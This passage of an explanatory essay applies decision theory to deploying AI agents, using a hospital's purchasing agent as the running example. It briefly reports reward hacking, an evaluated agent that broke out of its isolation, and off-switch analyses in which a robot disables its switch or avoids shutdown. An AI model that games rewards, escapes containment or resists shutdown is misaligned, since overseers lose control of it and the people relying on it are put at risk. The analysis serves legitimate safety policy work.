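Two measures limit the damage. A treatment-rate constraint fixes the share of each group that the AI must treat, so the AI chooses only which members to treat. An input restriction limits how much the AI's data can reveal about who will benefit.

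For example, suppose that 4 in 9 patients in a group would benefit. The designer sets the quota at 4/9 and does not restrict the AI's data. A friendly AI treats exactly the right patients, for a payoff of 4/9. A hostile AI fills the quota from the 5/9 who would be harmed, for a payoff of −4/9. If the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the score is

5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9 = −1/9.

The designer would do better to treat nobody and score 0. A smaller quota does not solve the problem, because without input restrictions, each unit of best-case gain adds an equal worst-case loss.

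Now suppose the designer gives the AI only data that cannot pick out any set of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit, and lowers the quota to 1/6. The data may still identify patients who are certain to benefit. A friendly AI can therefore fill the quota with them and earn 1/6. A hostile AI must treat a set in which at least a third benefit, so the payoff is at worst −1/18. The score is now

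5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/36,

which is better than treating nobody. The possible gain is three times the possible loss, because the restriction hinders the hostile AI more than the friendly one. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this lopsided restriction is optimal here. In groups where treatment usually helps, the designer should do the reverse and restrict information about who will certainly benefit.

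A designer can plot every possible policy by its best-case and worst-case payoffs, then discard any policy that another beats on both. Fudenberg and Liang call the boundary of what remains the risk-reward frontier. Along it, the designer can improve the best case only by making the worst case worse. For one group with fixed data, the frontier is a straight line from ignoring the AI to relying on it as fully as the data allow. Tightening the quota moves the designer along this line, and choosing different data can shift the line.

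### Where to start relying on the AI

With several groups, the designer also has to decide which to entrust to the AI. Fudenberg and Liang prove that a cautious designer should start with the groups where the share who benefit is closest to one half, and add groups with shares further from one half as the weight on the worst case falls. They illustrate this with three age groups, for which their formulas give the following cut-offs.

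| Age group | Share who would benefit | Distance from one half | Rely on the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 6 points | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 20 points | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 40 points | 0.56 |

It makes sense to trust a suspect AI most in the youngest group, where the designer is least sure what to do. Among the over-75s, treating nobody is already right nine times in ten, and the designer cannot restrict the data enough to protect patients. Only 10 per cent of that group would benefit, so no restriction can guarantee that more than 10 per cent of the patients a hostile AI selects will benefit. In the youngest group, a tight restriction can raise that guarantee to nearly 44 per cent.

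*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also supports using expected value to decide which problems to delegate to an AI. It argues that delegating particular types of problem to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if the AI's better knowledge or wider reach brings large enough gains. Delegating every problem requires almost perfect alignment.

### From patients to purchases

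The difference between Fudenberg and Liang's two instruments is useful for planners. If the hospital network let its agent place only a random half of its orders, it would lose about half the savings and avoid about half the danger. Like a quota, this limits exposure without making each order safer. Moderate gives up a fifth of Unrestricted's earnings but removes nine tenths of the danger, because it restricts the kind of order the agent can place on its own. Designers should look for restrictions like this before reducing the planner's work overall.

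The advice to start near one half assumes that a mistake loses as much as a success gains, so it does not carry over so easily to the case of the forged certificates. There, an order saves 5 million dollars if the supplier is honest but leaves the network 995 million worse off if the supplier is a forger. The network breaks even on average only if the supplier is 99.5 per cent likely to be honest. Fudenberg and Liang extend their model to unequal gains and losses, which moves the dividing line from one half to the break-even point, but they leave out groups that fall between the two. Most new suppliers would be in this range, since they are probably honest but not 99.5 per cent certain to be.

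The model also assumes that the designer knows the share of successes in each group, but nobody knows that share for catastrophic hacks. Its AI obeys the quota and decides once, whereas a planner acts repeatedly and may find a way around its limits, as OpenAI's agents did. The model also allows only AIs that are fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed. A reward-hacking agent is neither, because it buys from the forger to save money and would buy from an honest supplier that charged less. The model's worst case may therefore be too pessimistic for ordinary reward hacking. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs and repeated decisions to later work.

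### What maximin can throw away

Sunstein takes maximin seriously as a rule for what he calls pure Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot put any limits on their probabilities. He thinks such cases are rare. More often the uncertainty is bounded, as in the network's range, and analysts know that a probability lies between two figures.

Some economists object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this confuses risk with uncertainty. Someone who ignores a known one-in-a-million chance is taking a risk, but someone who doesn't know the probabilities cannot tell whether the chance is that small. He concedes that the objection has some force when uncertainty is bounded and every probability in the range is tiny. The network can largely avoid the objection by applying maximin to *p* rather than to outcomes alone.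 If *p* were certainly between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, Unrestricted would have the best worst case, at 9.5 million dollars.

Even then, maximin can sacrifice a great deal for very little. Sunstein gives the example of a new technology that might bring 2 billion dollars a year in net benefits or might lose 10 million. Under maximin, a regulator without probabilities would have to ban it. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and lesser hazards with known probabilities from 1 to 90 per cent. If it spends heavily to remove even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for a serious hazard that is 90 per cent likely.

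Maximin has another weakness when some state of the world is terrible whatever anyone does. Suppose an earthquake would cost the network 2,000 million dollars at Moderate or Strict and 1,999 million at Unrestricted, whatever *p* is. If the board counts the earthquake as possible, it is the worst case for every setting, and a board following maximin would choose Unrestricted because of a 1 million dollar difference. Puppe and Schlag (2007) call this focus on the lowest payoffs, however low they are, a central objection to maximin. They find that the axioms the mathematician John Milnor used to characterise the rule allow people to ignore a state if its payoffs are always lower than those in every other state.

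The same weakness has affected the training of AI agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a proxy goal in training instead of the intended one. If some training levels offer little reward however well an agent plays, training it to improve its worst result doesn't reward it for doing better in the other levels. In the paper's experiments, maximin training did not produce agents that performed capably in any level. Using regret avoids this problem because it compares each result with the best possible result in the same state. In the earthquake, no setting's regret would exceed 1 million dollars.

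Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. For the network, moving from Unrestricted to Moderate improves the worst value by 88 million dollars and costs at most 1.91 million. Moving from Moderate to Strict improves it by 5 million and costs at most 4.99 million. The answers give a strong reason to leave Unrestricted but almost no help in choosing between Moderate and Strict.

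He accepts that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. When a catastrophe of unknown probability is possible and waiting is unwise, he thinks strong protection is reasonable, even if people take too many precautions. Excess precautions are easier to accept when they cost only money than when they result in fewer nurses.

### The range and the weight are choices

Treating every possibility as equally likely, a rule known as the principle of insufficient reason, does not spare a board such judgements. Sunstein calls the rule essentially arbitrary. The board could apply it to the network's range in at least two ways and, not knowing the probabilities, has no reason to prefer either. If every value of *p* from 0.01 to 10 per cent is equally likely, the mean is 5.005 per cent and Strict is narrowly best. If every tenfold range is equally likely, as the safety team assumed earlier, the mean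 is 1.45 per cent and Moderate is best.

A different difficulty with Hurwicz's rule is that it uses only a plan's best and worst values. An example with three states shows how total ignorance leads to this. Plan A earns 0 in state 1 and 10 in states 2 and 3, while plan B earns 10 in state 1 and 0 in states 2 and 3. Each plan earns the same in states 2 and 3, so we can merge those states. Each plan then earns 10 in one state and 0 in the other, and someone who knows nothing about the states should be indifferent between them. The same person should be indifferent between plan B and plan C, which earns 10 only in state 3, because plan C is plan B with the states relabelled. Plan A must then be just as good as plan C, although it earns 10 more in state 2 and the same elsewhere.

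*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a general version of this argument and concludes that considering only the best and worst results is too restrictive. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) instead ranks an option's results from worst to best and weights each rank. This lets the middle cases count, but the board would have to justify more weights, and the answer could depend on how finely it divided the states.

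The network's choice of range is also a judgement. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that decision theory does not explain how people should decide which states are possible. The board will reject sensible settings if the range is too narrow, and keep settings it ought to reject if the range is too wide. For example, if the range stops at 1 per cent, Moderate beats Strict at every permitted *p*, so the board would drop Strict, which would be a mistake if *p* were really 8 per cent.

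They propose to soften the boundary by giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1. In the minimax regret version, the decision maker multiplies the regret in each state by its degree of membership. Suppose the network gives full membership to values of *p* up to 10 per cent and a membership of 0.1 to values above that, up to 50 per cent. At a *p* of 50 per cent, Moderate's regret of 45 million dollars counts as 4.5 million. Moderate's largest weighted regret is therefore still 5 million, and the board stays at Moderate. With a membership of 0.2, the same regret counts as 9 million, and the board moves to Strict.

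The method works less well with maximin. At a membership of 0.1, Strict's 3 million dollars would count as 0.3 million, so a state would look worse the less it belonged in the range. Dominitz and Manski therefore prefer the regret version. Their approach avoids a sharp boundary, but the network still has no obvious way to choose between memberships of 0.1 and 0.2.

### What the board should put on record

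Since all these rules require judgement, the board should at least let other people see what it decided. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that researchers should report the whole range that well-supported assumptions allow, rather than an exact figure that rests on assumptions too strong to defend. One bad practice he lists is choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. A board could easily do this by trying all three rules and reporting only the one that supports the setting it already wanted.

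To guard against this, the board should choose its rule before it sees the results, and record the rule along with any weight the rule uses. It should state the range for *p* and the evidence for each end, especially the upper end. It should also list every setting it considered, including those it rejected, and the loss it assumed for a catastrophe. It should then calculate how far each of these figures would have to change before it chose a different setting.

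For example, the board might record in its minutes that it considered values of *p* from 0.01 to 10 per cent, that the top figure was the safety team's judgement, and that it chose Moderate by minimax regret. It should add that it would have chosen Strict if the highest *p* had been above 11.9 per cent, if the loss had been above about 1,190 million dollars, or if Unrestricted had not been an option. A reader could then see that the case against Unrestricted is strong and that the choice between Moderate and Strict is close.

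## The value of waiting and learning

The hospital network's board has so far chosen a setting as if the choice were permanent. It could also pay for a test first, or pick a setting for a year and reconsider when it knows more. Both options take time or money, and the board can use expected value to work out when they are worth it. The probabilities here come from the safety team's belief that *p* is log-uniformly distributed between 0.01 and 10 per cent.

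### What it would be worth to know *p*

The value of information is how much better one expects to do by learning something before choosing. With what it knows now, the network's best choice is Moderate, which is worth about 6.55 million dollars a year. If it learned *p* exactly, it would stay at Moderate for some values of *p* and switch for others.

| If *p* turns out to be | Probability | Best setting | Average gain over Moderate (million dollars) | Probability × gain |
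|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.22% | 45% | Unrestricted | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.22% to 5% | 45% | Moderate | 0 | 0 |
| Above 5% | 10% | Strict | 2.21 | 0.22 |

Knowing *p* would therefore raise the expected yearly result by about 0.84 million dollars, to about 7.40 million. Nearly three quarters of that gain comes from the chance of learning that the agent is safe enough to run at Unrestricted, so a perfect safety test would help this network more by showing that it could loosen its restrictions than by catching a dangerous agent.

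The figure of 0.84 million dollars is also the most that any test of *p* could be worth for each year that its result stays valid. If the seller keeps the same model for five years, the network could pay up to about 4.2 million dollars for a test. If the seller replaces the model every year, the network would have to pay for a new test each time.

### Tests that are worth less, or nothing

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a company offers a test that sounds an alarm if *p* is above 5 per cent. The table compares a perfect version of this test with two imperfect ones.

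| Dangerous agents that set off the alarm | Other agents that set it off | Mean of *p* after an alarm | Best setting after an alarm | Worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 7.2% | Strict | $220,000 |
| 80% | 2% | 6.0% | Strict | $100,000 |
| 80% | 10% | 3.8% | Moderate | $0 |

The network should not pay for the test in the bottom row, because the result cannot change its choice of setting, however much the people who run the test learn. Nine agents in ten have a *p* below 5 per cent, so even with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, more than half of all alarms are false. After an alarm, the best setting is still Moderate. If there is no alarm, the mean falls to about 1 per cent and the best setting is again Moderate.

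A test that is worth nothing alone can still be valuable when run twice, though. If the network ran the bottom-row test twice, with independent errors, and both alarms sounded, the mean would be 6.4 per cent and Strict would be best. The two tests together would be worth about $104,000 a year. A board should also consider honestly whether any result would change its decision, because even the perfect test is a waste of money if the board will keep Moderate regardless.

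### Keeping a choice open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied choices that cannot be undone, such as flooding a valley for a dam. If people will know more next year about what the valley is worth, leaving it dry has an advantage that is left out of a simple comparison of averages, because they can still build the dam if the news favours it, but if they build now they cannot undo it if the news is bad. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that can still be changed after people learn more. Henry showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

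The network can face the same problem. Suppose the safety team rules out any *p* above 1 per cent, which lowers the mean to 0.215 per cent and makes Unrestricted the best setting by a small margin. Suppose also that the network will learn *p* exactly at the end of the year. It would dismiss its human buyers under Unrestricted, and might or might not be able to rehire them. The table gives expected values in millions of dollars.

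| Choice for the first year | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, if the network can rehire | 7.85 | 8.72 | 16.57 |
| Unrestricted, if it cannot | 7.85 | 7.85 | 15.70 |
| Moderate | 7.79 | 8.72 | 16.50 |

The network should start at Unrestricted if it can rehire. Otherwise it should start at Moderate, which keeps an option worth 870,000 dollars at a cost of about 65,000. This argument for caution doesn't require a precautionary principle or a dislike of risk. It uses the same probabilities and prices as the expected-value argument.

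Option value also gives no support to caution when the network can return the planner to its earlier setting whenever it likes. Option value concerns choices that the network would lose, which people often confuse with harm that cannot be undone. Injuries from unsterile gloves cannot be undone, but the 1,000 million dollar loss already includes them, so adding them as option value would count them twice. If a catastrophe would close the network, the board should add the value of everything the network could have done afterwards.

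Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that the prospect of knowledge does not always favour caution. They considered a society that uses a product whose residue builds up and may prove toxic. Using less of it now leaves people freer to act on what scientists find. But people who expect an answer can also adjust to it, which makes the future less risky and gives them less reason to hold back today. Caution wins in general only if

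absolute prudence > 2 × absolute risk aversion,

where risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble and prudence measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save for it. For the type of preferences that economists most often assume, the condition holds when relative risk aversion is below 1. Weitzman's dismal theorem used a value of 2, which fails it. The same assumption that makes extreme disasters dominate a calculation can therefore also imply that society should use more of the product now if it expects to learn. An irreversible choice pulls the other way, and the net result is then unclear.

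Opponents of regulation use option value too. In comments to the White House's science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) urges the government to apply existing laws and gather evidence before it imposes regulatory costs that it cannot reverse. This reasoning is valid where rules are harder to repeal than to pass. Whether it favours the regulator or the developer depends on whose mistake would be harder to undo, which varies from rule to rule.

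### Letting a person decide

A planner that asks before it acts also gains information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an artificial agent would have reason to ask. In the game, a robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

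Suppose the purchasing agent has such a goal and finds a new supplier. The order would save 5 million dollars if the supplier is honest and leave the network 995 million worse off if it is a forger. The agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it is honest. Ordering at once is worth

0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 995 = 4.00 million dollars.

If a human buyer can tell forgers from honest firms, proposing the order is worth 0.999 × $5 million, or $4.995 million, because the buyer will reject it if the firm is a forger. The agent gains almost a million dollars by asking, even though it was already nearly certain that the order was good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is an instance of the theorem that free information never lowers expected value, where the information is the human's decision. They prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never does worse by deferring, and does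 strictly better if it thinks the action might be either good or bad.

The robot's incentive to defer to a rational human grows with its uncertainty about the action's worth. If its belief about that worth follows a bell curve with a mean of 1, the gain from deferring is 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.40 when it is 2. The gain approaches zero as the standard deviation approaches zero.

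The result depends on each assumption. If the buyer catches nine in ten forgers but also turns away a fifth of honest suppliers, deferring is worth about 3.90 million dollars, and an agent that cares about the network does better by going around the buyer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable the switch if the human is fallible.

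The human must also know enough to judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot with private information should sometimes avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, the agent might have factory inspection records that the buyer has never seen. Giving the robot and human a limited way to share such information can even make the robot defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, look up the answer and then decide.

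The game's assumption about goals fits current planners least. An agent trained to maximise reported savings values the forger's order at 5 million dollars with no uncertainty, so a buyer's veto can only take that value away. To give an agent its own reason to defer, designers would have to build the kind of agent the game describes. Until they do, they have to impose deferral from outside, as the network does at Moderate.

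Designers cannot simply make the agent doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. A purchasing agent with thousands of possible suppliers would lose a lot of value if it were too uncertain.

### The learning that caution prevents

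A restricted planner reveals less about what an unrestricted one would do. At Strict, the agent never chooses a new supplier, so a clean year provides no evidence about *p*. A clean year at Unrestricted would lower the mean of the safety team's belief from 1.45 to 1.39 per cent, and a clean year at Moderate would lower it by about a tenth as much. Bringing the mean below 0.22 per cent would take about 113 clean network-years at Unrestricted or 1,140 at Moderate. (The rule of three required 1,350 at Unrestricted because it ignores the team's view that *p* may well be small.)

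If every network is cautious, then, nobody may ever find out that the caution is unnecessary. But finding out by experience is very expensive when the catastrophe is rare. Suppose 113 networks ran the agent at Unrestricted for a year. Under the team's belief, they should expect 1.6 catastrophes, with a 57 per cent chance of having none. Compared with Moderate, the trial would cost them about 1,240 million dollars in expected value. Even if they learned *p* exactly, the knowledge would have to be used for about 1,480 later network-years to be worth that much. A network that stayed out of the trial could also use the result without having taken the risk.

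The network can also learn about the agent without letting it order freely. An agent that must ask before it places an unusual order shows its buyers what it wanted to do, which they would not learn if it were confined to approved suppliers. The network could also run an unrestricted copy of the agent alongside the real one, recording the orders it would have placed but sending none. Auditors could then check those orders for forgers. This would take some computing and the auditors' time. Suppliers would not change their behaviour in response to the copy, as they might with a real buyer, and a capable agent might notice that its orders never arrive. Even so, the network would see far more than it does now of what the agent would do at Unrestricted.

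### How fast should a society adopt AI?

Economists have studied the same trade-off for whole societies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to go back. A planner should let a sector switch when

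yearly gain > yearly chance of a disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. In one example, that probability starts at 20 per cent, and a disastrous technology takes 20 years on average to cause its disaster. After 20 years without one, the probability is about 8 per cent, and after 40 years about 3 per cent. The planner should therefore allow the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and in the rest later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth lengthens the wait because the potential damage grows with the technology's power, and a short delay matters little for something that will eventually be so productive.

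The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so its caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning, as in Arrow and Fisher. However, the long delays depend a good deal on the chosen numbers. Both technologies are equally productive at first, so waiting initially sacrifices no output. With the slower growth, Acemoglu and Lensman's condition delays adoption in even the safest sector by about 18 years. They say the right values are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse.

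They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use. In Gans's model, society chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption.

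Suppose each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the AI is harmful, damage of 4, and that next period's results count for 90 per cent of this period's. Gans's welfare function then gives the following levels of adoption for the first period. (Two of the cut-offs printed in the 2024 manuscript do not follow from that function, so the table does not use them.)

| Chance that the AI is harmful | Can society withdraw it later? | No learning | Learning by doing | A laboratory that finds harm half the time |
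|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | No | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | No | 0% | 45% | 0% |

At 27 per cent, the AI's expected damage exceeds its benefit, given what people know now. If they can withdraw it and can learn about it only by using it, they should still adopt it everywhere, accepting a small expected loss, and keep it if no harm appears. If they cannot withdraw it, they should adopt it partially. If they can learn in a laboratory instead, this reason for early use disappears, and where adoption is permanent, waiting is justified even for an AI that looks worthwhile.

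Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how people learn, and the answer probably depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory tests to work for products like drugs, but to miss harms that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation or a social media algorithm slowly changing behaviour. Laboratory tests can show whether the purchasing agent accepts a forged certificate, but they are less likely to show how forgers will behave once they know that a machine is buying.

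Learning by doing works well in Gans's model because full adoption always reveals the harm within one period. This assumption is reasonable for harms that are common if they exist at all, but not for a hack that happens once in 500 years. A society could adopt the agent widely, see no harm for some time and be no safer. The case for speeding up adoption in order to learn is therefore weakest for rare reward hacking, the kind that makes a designer want caution.

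### Beta tests and sandboxes

A society can also learn from a small trial. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer who can release a system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. In their model, the best policy is for the regulator to allow full release if it is fairly sure that the external harm is small. Otherwise, the regulator requires a limited test and uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. Their example of such a test is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

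The best size for the test depends on how society's future gain from the information compares with the immediate net harm from each participant's use. That net harm counts damage to people outside the test and subtracts the benefit to the participant. Suppose 1,000 hospital networks might use an agent, a trial with 100 of them is certain to be informative, and a smaller trial with n networks has a √(n/100) chance of being informative. If the future gain per network is a twentieth of the immediate net harm to society per participant, the formula of Guerreiro and colleagues gives a best trial size of about 6 networks. If it is a tenth, the best trial has 25 networks and a 50 per cent chance of being informative.

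Guerreiro and colleagues also conclude that if a release is irreversible, the regulator should approve or forbid it without a test. But they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which leaves no time for anyone to use the results. Even if a trial in 25 networks could not be withdrawn, its results might still show whether the other 975 should join, which is why Gans finds partial adoption best in a similar case. Policy conclusions in this field are sensitive to such modelling choices. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the work, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, and preferred testing combined with liability for harm.

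Regulators already run trials of this kind, known as regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products on a limited scale under supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. More than 50 regulators have since followed, and the EU's AI Act provides for them too. (Acemoglu and Lensman use the word differently, for a rule that frees low-risk sectors to adopt AI and makes the others wait.)

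Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, explains when such a trial is better than a decision. A regulator can wrongly block a safe product or wrongly allow a harmful one. The important quantity is

expected cost of wrongly blocking / expected cost of wrongly allowing.

The regulator should block the product if this ratio is low, allow it if the ratio is high, and wait and monitor in between. The width of that middle range depends on how well the regulator can use the available science to tell safe products from harmful ones. If it can't tell them apart at all, it would learn nothing by waiting, so there is no middle range, and it should allow the product when the ratio is above 1 and block it when the ratio is below 1.

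A sandbox can raise the ratio of the expected loss from blocking an agent to the expected loss from letting it run. Suppose a purchasing agent has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, in which case blocking it would lose 20 million dollars of savings over its lifetime. If it is dangerous, a full release would lose 1,000 million. The ratio is (0.9 × 20) / (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.18. Now suppose a trial holds all goods from new suppliers in quarantine until a laboratory has checked them, which limits the loss to 150 million. The ratio rises to 1.2, because the trial reduces the loss a dangerous agent could cause, but blocking a safe agent would still lose all its savings.

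A limited trial reduces the possible loss only if its limits hold. OpenAI's agents were inside a supposedly isolated evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face. The loss from a trial of such a system may therefore be close to the loss from its release. Kaivanto also cautions that sandboxes have limitations, which matter particularly for general-purpose AI.

### What a delay or a deployment has to deliver

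Anyone who wants to wait, or to deploy in order to learn, should have to say what people will learn, by when, and whether they can reverse the harm if the news is bad.

Suppose a manager wants to keep the agent at Strict for a year while researchers measure *p*. That costs about 3.55 million dollars more than Moderate. Even a perfect result is worth only 0.84 million a year, so to recover the cost, the network would have to use the result for more than four years, and the seller would have to leave the model unchanged for that long. The manager must also explain why the researchers could not do the same work with the agent at Moderate. If they could, the year at Strict would add no knowledge, and the manager would have to justify it as protection.

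Recording an unrestricted copy's orders for six months, with the real agent at Moderate, is better on every count than a year at Unrestricted, which a salesman might propose as a way to gather evidence. The year at Unrestricted would lose the network about 11 million dollars in expected value. A clean year would not change the network's choice, and a bad year would injure patients. With the recording, auditors could say in advance which orders would make the board tighten the setting and how many clean ones would make it relax. Nobody would have to reverse anything, because the copy's orders would never reach a supplier. The board should still check the seller's release schedule before it pays, because if a new model replaced the agent in month five, the study would cover an agent the network no longer uses.

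## The argument that competition erodes caution nobody can see working

So far, the hospital network has chosen the setting of its purchasing agent. In practice, the company that develops the agent settles much of its caution before any hospital buys it, and that company has rivals. Many people who write about AI safety expect this rivalry to wear caution away. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

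1. Caution lowers the performance that customers can see.
2. The benefit of caution is a disaster that does not happen, which nobody can see.
3. Customers and investors reward what they see.
4. A developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster.
5. Competition therefore makes developers less cautious than each of them would like to be.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition might erode caution. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. They end up in much the same positions as before, but all of them spend less on safety than they would prefer.

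The argument is that competition erodes caution both because some of the harm falls on other people and because customers cannot observe the benefit of caution. People often confuse these two causes, but either can reduce caution without the other, and they need different remedies.

### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose the developer runs the agent itself and keeps everything the agent earns, but goes bankrupt once it has lost 50 million dollars. The hospitals and their patients bear the other 950 million dollars of losses from a catastrophe. The developer's expected values, in millions of dollars a year, are 10 − 50*p* for Unrestricted, 8 − 5*p* for Moderate and 3 for Strict.

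The developer therefore prefers Unrestricted to Moderate until *p* reaches about 4.4 per cent. If it had to count the whole loss, it would switch at 0.22 per cent. It never prefers Strict, because moving there from Moderate gives up 5 million dollars a year, at least as much as the remaining danger could cost it even if *p* were 100 per cent. At the safety team's mean of 1.45 per cent, the developer expects to make 9.3 million dollars a year from Unrestricted, while the developer, hospitals and patients together expect to lose 4.5 million.

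This calculation includes no competitor, so a monopoly would make the same choice. The natural remedy is to make developers pay for more of the harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out how much a monopolist should pay. In their model, its incentives match society's when

total harm / developer's liability = total benefit / developer's profit.

For example, a developer that keeps only a tenth of the agent's earnings should be liable for a tenth of the loss, or 100 million dollars. It would then switch from Unrestricted to Moderate when *p* reached 0.22 per cent, which is when society would want it to switch. If it could lose only 50 million dollars, it would not switch until *p* reached 0.44 per cent.

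### Why two developers may both regret their choice

Competition gives developers a reason for incaution that a monopolist does not have. Suppose two developers share a market that yields 20 million dollars a year in profit. If they choose the same setting, each gets 10 million. If one chooses Unrestricted and the other Moderate, the Unrestricted agent reports larger savings, so its developer gets 15 million and the other gets 5 million. Suppose also that *p* is 1 per cent and that a catastrophe costs the developer responsible 300 million dollars. Its expected loss is then 3 million a year at Unrestricted and 0.3 million at Moderate. The table gives one developer's expected profit in millions of dollars.

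| This developer's setting | Rival at Moderate | Rival at Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Unrestricted | 12.0 | 7.0 |

A developer earns more at Unrestricted whatever the rival does. Both therefore choose it and make 7 million each, although they would have made 9.7 million each at Moderate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would gain from a rule that held them to Moderate, even if no patients were harmed at Unrestricted.

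But the dilemma disappears if the developers have enough to lose. Choosing Unrestricted brings in an extra 5 million dollars of business and raises the developer's expected loss by 0.9 per cent of its liability. If a catastrophe cost the developer more than about 556 million dollars, it would choose Moderate whatever its rival did, even if customers still could not see the benefit. The developer also has to estimate *p* correctly, because one that put *p* at 0.1 per cent would choose Unrestricted unless it stood to lose more than 5.6 billion dollars.

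### Caution that buyers cannot check

A hospital network that would bear the loss from a catastrophe has good reason to pay for caution, but it has trouble telling whether it is getting any. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, low-quality goods can drive better ones out of the market.

In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth less than 1 want to sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and buyers will pay only 0.75. At a price of 0.75, the owners of cars worth more than 0.75 also withdraw, and buyers will pay only 0.56. Buyers will pay less than the asking price whatever it is, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than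 to its owner.

The same could happen to purchasing agents. Suppose two agents behave identically from day to day, and each earns a network 8 million dollars a year. The first developer spends a million dollars a year per customer on tests that cut the yearly probability of catastrophe from *p* to *p*/10. The second skips the tests. If *p* is 1.45 per cent, the first agent is worth about 6.6 million dollars a year to the network, and the second loses it about 6.5 million. If the network cannot tell them apart and thinks each equally common, an agent is worth almost nothing to it on average. The network will not pay enough to cover the first developer's tests, so that developer has to stop testing or leave the market. This result does not depend on harm to outsiders, because the network bears the whole loss in this example.

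Akerlof also lists institutions that help buyers, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee works if only a careful seller can afford to offer it. Suppose both developers promise to compensate the network for a catastrophe, up to 50 million dollars. On average, the promise would cost the careful developer about 70,000 dollars a year and the careless one about 720,000. The careless developer could make the promise and still save money by skipping the tests, so the network can't use the guarantee to tell them apart. If the promise covered the full 1,000 million dollars, it would cost the careless developer about 13 million a year more than the careful one, and only the careful one could afford it. But a developer that can lose only 50 million dollars cannot credibly promise 1,000 million without an insurer, so a limit on what developers can lose also makes their caution harder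 to prove.

Brand names work because disappointed customers can take their business elsewhere. This protects buyers well against torn gloves but poorly against the catastrophic hack, because at a *p* of 1.45 per cent a network would run for about 70 years on average before suffering one.

Licensing is more promising. Inspectors can check how well an airline maintains its engines even though passengers can't. If developers could easily prove their caution, buyers' suspicion might even favour cautious developers. The safest developer would publish its proof, buyers would think worse of those that stayed silent, and the next safest would then have a reason to publish too. Lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's. An inspector could not measure *p*, but could check whether a person approves each new supplier and whether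 the developer ran the tests it claims.

### Work that earns a bonus and work that does not

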